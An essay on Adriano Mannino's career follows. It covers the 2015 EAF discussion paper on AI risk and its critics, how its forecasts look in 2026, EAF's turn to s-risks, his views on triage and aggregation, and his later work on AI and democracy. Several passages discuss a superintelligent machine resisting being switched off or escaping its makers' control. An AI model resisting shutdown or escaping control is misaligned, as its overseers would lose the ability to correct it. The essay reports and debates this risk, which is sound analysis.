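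The paper took CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries run together, as its model for international collaboration. It argued that economic and military competition would almost certainly lead to a dangerous arms race in which developers sacrifice safety for speed. Countries that do the research together have less reason to race each other. The paper rejected a ban on all risky AI research as unworkable because the work would quickly move to countries with lower safety standards.

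The ethics committees would resemble those that review animal experiments. They would supervise research on neuromorphic computers and simulated living beings to avoid or at least delay creating artificial beings that can suffer. It is a little surprising that Mannino's circle trusted this model, since Sentience Politics complained that such committees are often a formality for primates, which are much easier than computers to recognise as suffering beings.

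A month later, EAF published an English summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It contains the same six measures, but at least one claim is weaker. The German text calls it "probable" that by the end of the century some AIs will be as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees, while the English summary calls this only "plausible".

### Reception and objections

The paper appeared at the same time as the "Digital-Manifest", a German-language manifesto on digital technology and society. An interview with Metzinger, the paper's best-known author, followed. The anthology *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*, whose title compares a possible AI disaster to the 2011 nuclear accident in Japan, later reprinted the interview as Metzinger (2017). Metzinger also recommended the paper as an introduction to the literature in *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

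Mannino also made the argument about the off switch in Telepolis, an online magazine of the German publisher Heise. The headline was that anyone who thinks we can simply pull the plug in an emergency is mistaken. The article is the only item about AI in the Parmenides Foundation's published list of his media work. The list's pieces from Swiss outlets are about giving, hospital triage and the optimisation of human beings. The paper's Swiss support came from academics, Helbing in Zurich and Helmert in Basel.

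Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, had argued against such warnings a few months earlier. In an interview with the trade magazine Computerwoche (2015), he called the claim that AI could become independent and threaten humanity science fiction. He said that his respect for human intelligence had grown over more than 30 years in the field. In everyday tasks, he said, machines did not even reach preschool level, and none could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He also recalled that after earlier waves of hype, disappointed funders in the United States had cut research drastically.

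Wahlster worried about cyberattacks, programming errors and criminal misuse of AI, and he wanted self-learning systems to explain their proposals. If a system in a nuclear power station recommends an emergency shutdown, the operator must be able to ask why, and should not carry it out if the explanation makes no sense to her. This is close to the paper's own principles for present systems. Wahlster disagreed with the paper mainly about the distant future, and there he argued largely from what machines could not yet do. Mannino and his colleagues could reply that this is weak evidence of what machines will be able to do in 50 years, and that even conservative assumptions leave a chance of human-level AI this century that is too large to neglect.

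Later critics objected more to the priority given to AI safety than to the forecast. In the Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety ‘Rather Speculative Long-Termism’?* (2019), Singer, whose pond argument had inspired the movement, said that too many resources were going into "rather speculative long-termism". He did not mind if some people funded AI safety, but he thought there were better uses of money. The objection is awkward for Mannino's circle because it applies their own rule that donors should compare effects. A project to make superintelligence safe cannot count the deaths it prevents the way a bed net charity can.

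AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, makes the related charge of distraction in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks that superintelligence gets far too much attention while highly capable models already need urgent regulation. The charge fits the 2015 paper poorly, since half of its main chapters concern present algorithms and jobs, and it demanded immediate safety duties for manufacturers. But the paper also said that one could reasonably consider the long-term risks of AI greater than those of global warming, a claim that readers remember better than a demand for transparent credit ratings.

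The hardest objection concerns tiny probabilities. If the invented calculation also counted ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) future people, a billion francs would save as many expected lives as before even if it lowered the risk by less than one in ten billion, an effect nobody could detect. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whose abstract appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, object that one prominent argument from the value of the long-term future goes too far because it implies that humanity should reduce such risks even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people living today. They argue that democratic governments cannot base their policy on that.

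Mannino and colleagues partly avoid this problem. They call for action only if the probability is more than infinitesimal, though they do not specify a threshold. The lives of people already alive are also enough to justify considerable spending on safety. Their worst case, astronomically many suffering machines, is more vulnerable to the problem because the argument there depends mostly on the huge numbers.

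### The forecasts and proposals in 2026

EAF's English summary now opens with a notice that the paper is out of date and does not necessarily represent EAF's current views, but the timelines have held up well. In the survey cited in the paper, a majority of the hundred most-cited AI experts thought it likely that machines would reach human-level intelligence in the first half of this century. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if the answers can be checked. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If they are even roughly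 right, the surveyed experts were too cautious. Wahlster's comparison with preschool children is obsolete, but whether a superintelligence would escape control is still an open question.

The 47 per cent figure is harder to check. Frey and Osborne's period runs until 2033, and they estimated which jobs machines could do, not how many people would lose theirs. Even in call centres, which are heavily exposed to chatbots, global employment was only 5.3 per cent below its peak, according to Revelio Labs in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The paper's advice on education looks worse in hindsight. It said that programming skills were becoming much more important, but Infobae reported in October 2026 that the AI company Anthropic's model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September.

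Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a similar position to the paper's on a ban but demands more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposes a general pause and proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. The conditions on research grants that Mannino and colleagues wanted would not apply to a company that pays for its own research, so a power to block training fills a gap. Their argument against a ban was really an argument against a ban by one country alone. If the international coordination they recommended succeeded, research would have fewer countries to move to, and a ban would be more practical.

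Metzinger later called for a narrower ban. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he demanded a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. Because a conscious machine has no obvious commercial advantage over an unconscious one, there may be little incentive to move such research abroad. That incentive would grow if consciousness turns out to be a by-product of greater intelligence, since the moratorium would then cover much of the most profitable work in AI. Metzinger had reason to doubt that industry would cooperate. He told the university magazine *Forschung & Lehre* (2021) that in an EU expert group on AI, mainly business representatives had stopped more serious ethical approaches early on.

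The 2015 discussion paper proposed ethics committees for work on neuromorphic computers and simulated living beings. These committees would not have covered the leading language models that people argue about today, because those models run on ordinary chips. The paper also warned that ordinary computers might suffer, so its proposal was narrower than that warning required.

Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, has started by restricting how users treat them. It banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). The rule applies only to extreme cases and exempts research, which Mannino and colleagues wanted supervised.

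Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He also considers protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, December 2026). The 2015 paper gives some support to this worry, since its argument centres on the danger of a machine that resists being switched off. But Suleyman objects to what developers teach their models, and an ethics committee can review an experiment without teaching the machine anything.

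## His resignation and his later work

Mannino left EAF about a year after the AI paper appeared. EAF announced in an undated notice that the board had accepted his resignation as president and as a member. It cited strategic differences between him and the management, his plans to concentrate on research and writing, and possible conflicts of interest from new projects he wanted to co-found. EAF added that both sides still shared the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings and would achieve more by working separately.

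He most likely resigned in the last weeks of 2016. The *EA Newsletter* of 5 January 2017 reported that he had left the board to work on his own projects. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Review 2017* dates a "change in executive management" to the end of 2016 but does not name him there. The president of a board need not be an executive, so the phrase may cover other changes too.

It is less clear when his other roles ended. He was president of Sentience Politics in 2016 and had helped start REG. Both were EAF projects at the time, so he may have left them when he left the board, but EAF's notice does not mention either project. GBS Schweiz had handed over its activities and funds a year earlier, so any role he still had there was probably small.

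EAF did not explain what the strategic differences were, and Mannino has apparently not published his own account. During 2016 EAF had doubled its staff to about 25 full-time posts and, according to its *Our plans for 2017*, opened a headquarters in Berlin and expanded to three new continents. In a review a year later, EAF judged that it had grown too fast without enough long-term planning. It was down to 18.5 posts, had loosened central control over its projects and no longer saw itself as a think tank, so it expected to write few policy papers of the kind Mannino had co-written. The review was written only by the side that stayed and does not say who had argued for what, so these later changes do not establish that Mannino had wanted the expansion and the management had not.

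He did not fall out with everyone. Three of his five co-authors on the AI paper were on EAF's board in June 2017, according to the Foundational Research Institute's *Annual Financial Statement 2016*. They were David Althaus, Thomas Metzinger and Lukas Gloor, who was by then the president. Four years later, Metzinger signed a statement on medical triage with Mannino.

### What became of EAF

EAF soon gave up most of its work for animals. In 2017 it split Sentience Politics into two independent organisations. One kept the name and the Swiss ballot initiatives. The other, the Sentience Institute, took over research on how to campaign for animals and received $60,000 to start with. EAF admitted that the separation had followed long uncertainty and strenuous talks. That November, Sentience Politics had its first major success when 60 per cent of voters in the city of Zurich supported a measure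 to promote environmentally friendly food. The measure had begun as a "vegan initiative", so it is hard to tell how many of its supporters were voting for animals.

EAF kept its research on wild animals as a side project. Its staff used ecology, biology and economics to look for policies that would reduce suffering in nature, much as Mannino had recommended in 2015. They published five papers in their first six months.

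The main change was a shift towards s-risks. EAF's new vision was a world without extreme suffering, and it paid special attention to steering the future away from such suffering. The Foundational Research Institute worked on what it called suffering-focused AI safety, which asked which failures would cause the most suffering and how to prevent them. Most people who work on AI safety want the future to go as well as possible, and the institute thought other researchers neglected its question.

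When EAF made its plans for 2018, it was also raising money and building a German-speaking community, but two years later its mission had narrowed further. In *Effective Altruism Foundation*, a post on the plans for 2020, Jonas Vollmer described the mission as building a global community of researchers and professionals working to reduce s-risks. The research agenda concerned cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI. Vollmer also announced that the organisation would change its name to fit the new strategy, and it became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

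This was very different from poker players funding bed nets, but it did not reverse what Mannino had stood for, because the worst case in the AI paper he signed in 2015 was already an s-risk. The original Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, with Althaus as its president. EAF's website still listed both the Swiss foundation and a German sister organisation in 2026.

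### Should the numbers count?

Mannino went on to write about a problem underlying the charity rankings. REG recommended charities partly by how much money they needed to save one life, which assumes that saving five people is better than saving one. The American philosopher John Taurek denied this in 1977. In his example, six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek thought he would toss a coin to decide who gets the drug if all six were strangers to him.

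Taurek's reason is that no single person suffers all five deaths. If the one person dies, he loses everything he has, and so does each of the five if they die. The outcome is worse for whoever does not get the drug, but Taurek sees no further person for whom the five deaths together are worse than the one. On his view, anyone who says that five deaths are simply worse has to explain for whom they are worse.

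Utilitarians answer by aggregation, which means adding up benefits and harms across individuals to decide which outcome is better. Lumer's *Aggregierung und Maximierung* begins with Francis Hutcheson's 1725 formula, "the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers". The formula's two aims can conflict, for instance if one policy makes a few people very happy and another makes many people slightly happy. Adding everything up resolves the conflict. The classic objection is that this treats separate people as if they were one person, who can accept a loss in return for a gain elsewhere.

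Some philosophers have proposed a compromise between Taurek and the utilitarians: draw one of the six names at random, and if it belongs to one of the five, save all five. The three rules give these results:

| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the larger group | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Draw one of six names | 17% | 83% | 4.3 |

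Most people would save the five, and flipping a coin looks even worse if we replace the five with a million. But hardly anyone thinks we should let one person die to spare a million people a mild headache, although enough headaches would outweigh a death if we simply added them up. Many philosophers therefore add up only harms of roughly similar seriousness. This fits both cases, but it has the weakness Ord found in threshold views about pain, since a chain of small steps leads from a death down to a headache.

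### Mannino on triage and aggregation

In 2020 Mannino and the philosopher Nikil Mukerji published a short book on Covid-19. Kraft's review *Nikil Mukerji, Adriano Mannino* (2020) says they were the first academic philosophers to respond to the pandemic with a book instead of blog posts and newspaper articles. They called their approach "philosophy in real time" and wanted to ground it in an ethics of catastrophe. In 2021 Mannino published *Wen rette ich, und wenn ja, wie viele?* ("Whom do I save, and if so, how many?"), a book on triage, the choice of whom to treat first when there is not enough treatment for everyone.

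Parts of that book went into a statement on triage by Mannino, Metzinger and five others, which the Hans-Albert-Institut published. It criticises the German Ethics Council, which said in March 2020 that the state must not distinguish between patients by how long they have left to live. Mannino and his co-authors think that doctors can take remaining years into account without being utilitarians. A utilitarian gives the last ventilator to the younger patient because saving her produces more total value, and the older patient gets no chance. But doctors can also compare the two patients as individuals and see that the younger one has more to lose.

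With only two patients, both methods can favour the younger one, but in larger groups they can give different answers. Suppose there is enough of a scarce drug to save either one young woman with 60 years ahead of her or 13 older patients with five years each. A utilitarian who counts years saves the 13, because together they have 65 years to lose. Comparing patients one by one favours the young woman, because she has more to lose than any of the others. Letting 13 people die to save her is hard to accept, which suggests that a triage rule can't rest only on comparing individuals. The statement does not require this result, since it treats remaining years as one of many possible criteria. The argument about years also doesn't settle whether saving five people should take priority over saving one when all six have the same to lose.

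Mannino's later essays address aggregation directly. The Parmenides Foundation lists three from 2023, then still forthcoming. Their titles concern whether the number counts, efficiency versus justice in health care, and altruism as "indeterminate" between aggregative and non-aggregative versions. The first two were meant for a handbook on utilitarianism. Andrić and Gesang's *Handbuch Utilitarismus*, published online in 2025 and in print in 2026, includes a chapter by him called "Aggregationsskepsis" (scepticism about aggregation). A handbook author has to present a position whether or not he holds it, so the title is only modest evidence that Mannino is a sceptic himself. The essay on altruism is more telling, because its title implies that wanting to help others does not settle whether to add up the benefits to different people.

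If that is his view, it changes the reasons for the early programme's advice more than the advice itself. Singer compares providing a guide dog for one blind person with funding operations that restore the sight of 800. A sceptic can choose the operations without relying on the number of patients, because each patient regains her sight while the dog's owner stays blind. A sceptic can also support giving money to the very poor, because they gain more from each franc than richer people do.

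Bed nets are harder, because a donor might have to choose between preventing one death and preventing five. But donors rarely know whom they will save. Suppose that Taurek's six people must agree on a rule before they know which of them will need the whole supply. If they agree to save the larger group, each has a five in six chance of surviving, or 83 per cent. The coin gives each of them 50 per cent and the draw 72 per cent. All six therefore have a selfish reason to prefer saving the larger group, and nobody has to add up anything across people. This makes cost per life saved a reasonable guide for a malaria charity. It's a worse guide when we know in advance who will lose out, such as patients with a rare disease that is expensive to treat. Von Schnurbein's worry about the blind neighbour is strongest in such cases.

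Scepticism about whether numbers matter morally would do more damage to the work on s-risks. An astronomical number of suffering machines is the worst case largely because of the number, and Taurek would ask for whom a trillion victims are worse than a thousand. A milder sceptic, who still adds up equally severe harms, can agree that it is the worst case. Mannino would break with the early programme if he followed Taurek all the way, but the triage statement does not commit him to that.

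### Democracy in the age of AI

Mannino took his doctorate in Munich at the chair of Julian Nida-Rümelin, a prominent critic of the view that only consequences determine what is right. He then became a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, at a centre for ethics, science and the public. He also co-founded a data company and the Solon Center, a policy institute connected with the Parmenides Foundation. Either could be one of the "new projects" that EAF mentioned in its notice but did not name.

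His interest in democracy and digital technology goes back at least to 2020, when he published a chapter on whether a liberal democracy can justify banning fake news. The title of a radio piece he wrote for Deutschlandfunk, the German public broadcaster, was in favor of a ban, at least on deliberate lies. In 2023 he returned to AI, writing "Krisenpotenziale der Künstlichen Intelligenz" ("The Crisis Potential of Artificial Intelligence") with Marina Moreno and Mukerji for a series on media and digital ethics. He also gave a talk called "Democracy in the Age of AI" at I2SC, an institute for societal computing. The institute announced that he would be a Technology and Human Rights Fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center from September 2025.

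According to the Harvard Kennedy School, his project there, "Protecting Democracy in the Digital Age", starts from the observation that democracy is in retreat in many states and that rapid advances in AI amplify some of the authoritarian threats. Mannino wants to find out which AI-related threats to liberal democracies are the most serious, and which short- and long-term strategies against them are the most effective for activists, policymakers and philanthropists. His recommendations are meant to help them decide where to put their limited resources. He draws on political science, economics and moral theory, and on the practical knowledge of civil society groups.

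The 2015 paper was mainly about the risks that a machine could escape its makers' control and that machines themselves could be harmed. The description of the Harvard project is instead about the danger from people who use AI against democratic institutions, and mentions neither of the earlier risks. This need not mean that Mannino has changed his mind about superintelligence, since a research fellowship covers one topic, and I2SC still lists animal welfare among his interests. The two concerns are also connected, because in 2015 he and his colleagues relied on governments to regulate AI and cooperate across borders, and citizens can hardly hold a government to that if it has used AI to escape their control.

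His method has changed less than his subject. Power for Democracies, which funds the project and which he advises, is a non-profit that evaluates civil society initiatives for democracy, roughly as GiveWell evaluates charities. Von Schnurbein had complained that rankings leave out work on human rights and institutions, and Mannino is now trying to compare work of this kind. This will be harder than comparing malaria charities, because researchers cannot randomly assign countries to keep or lose their democracy.
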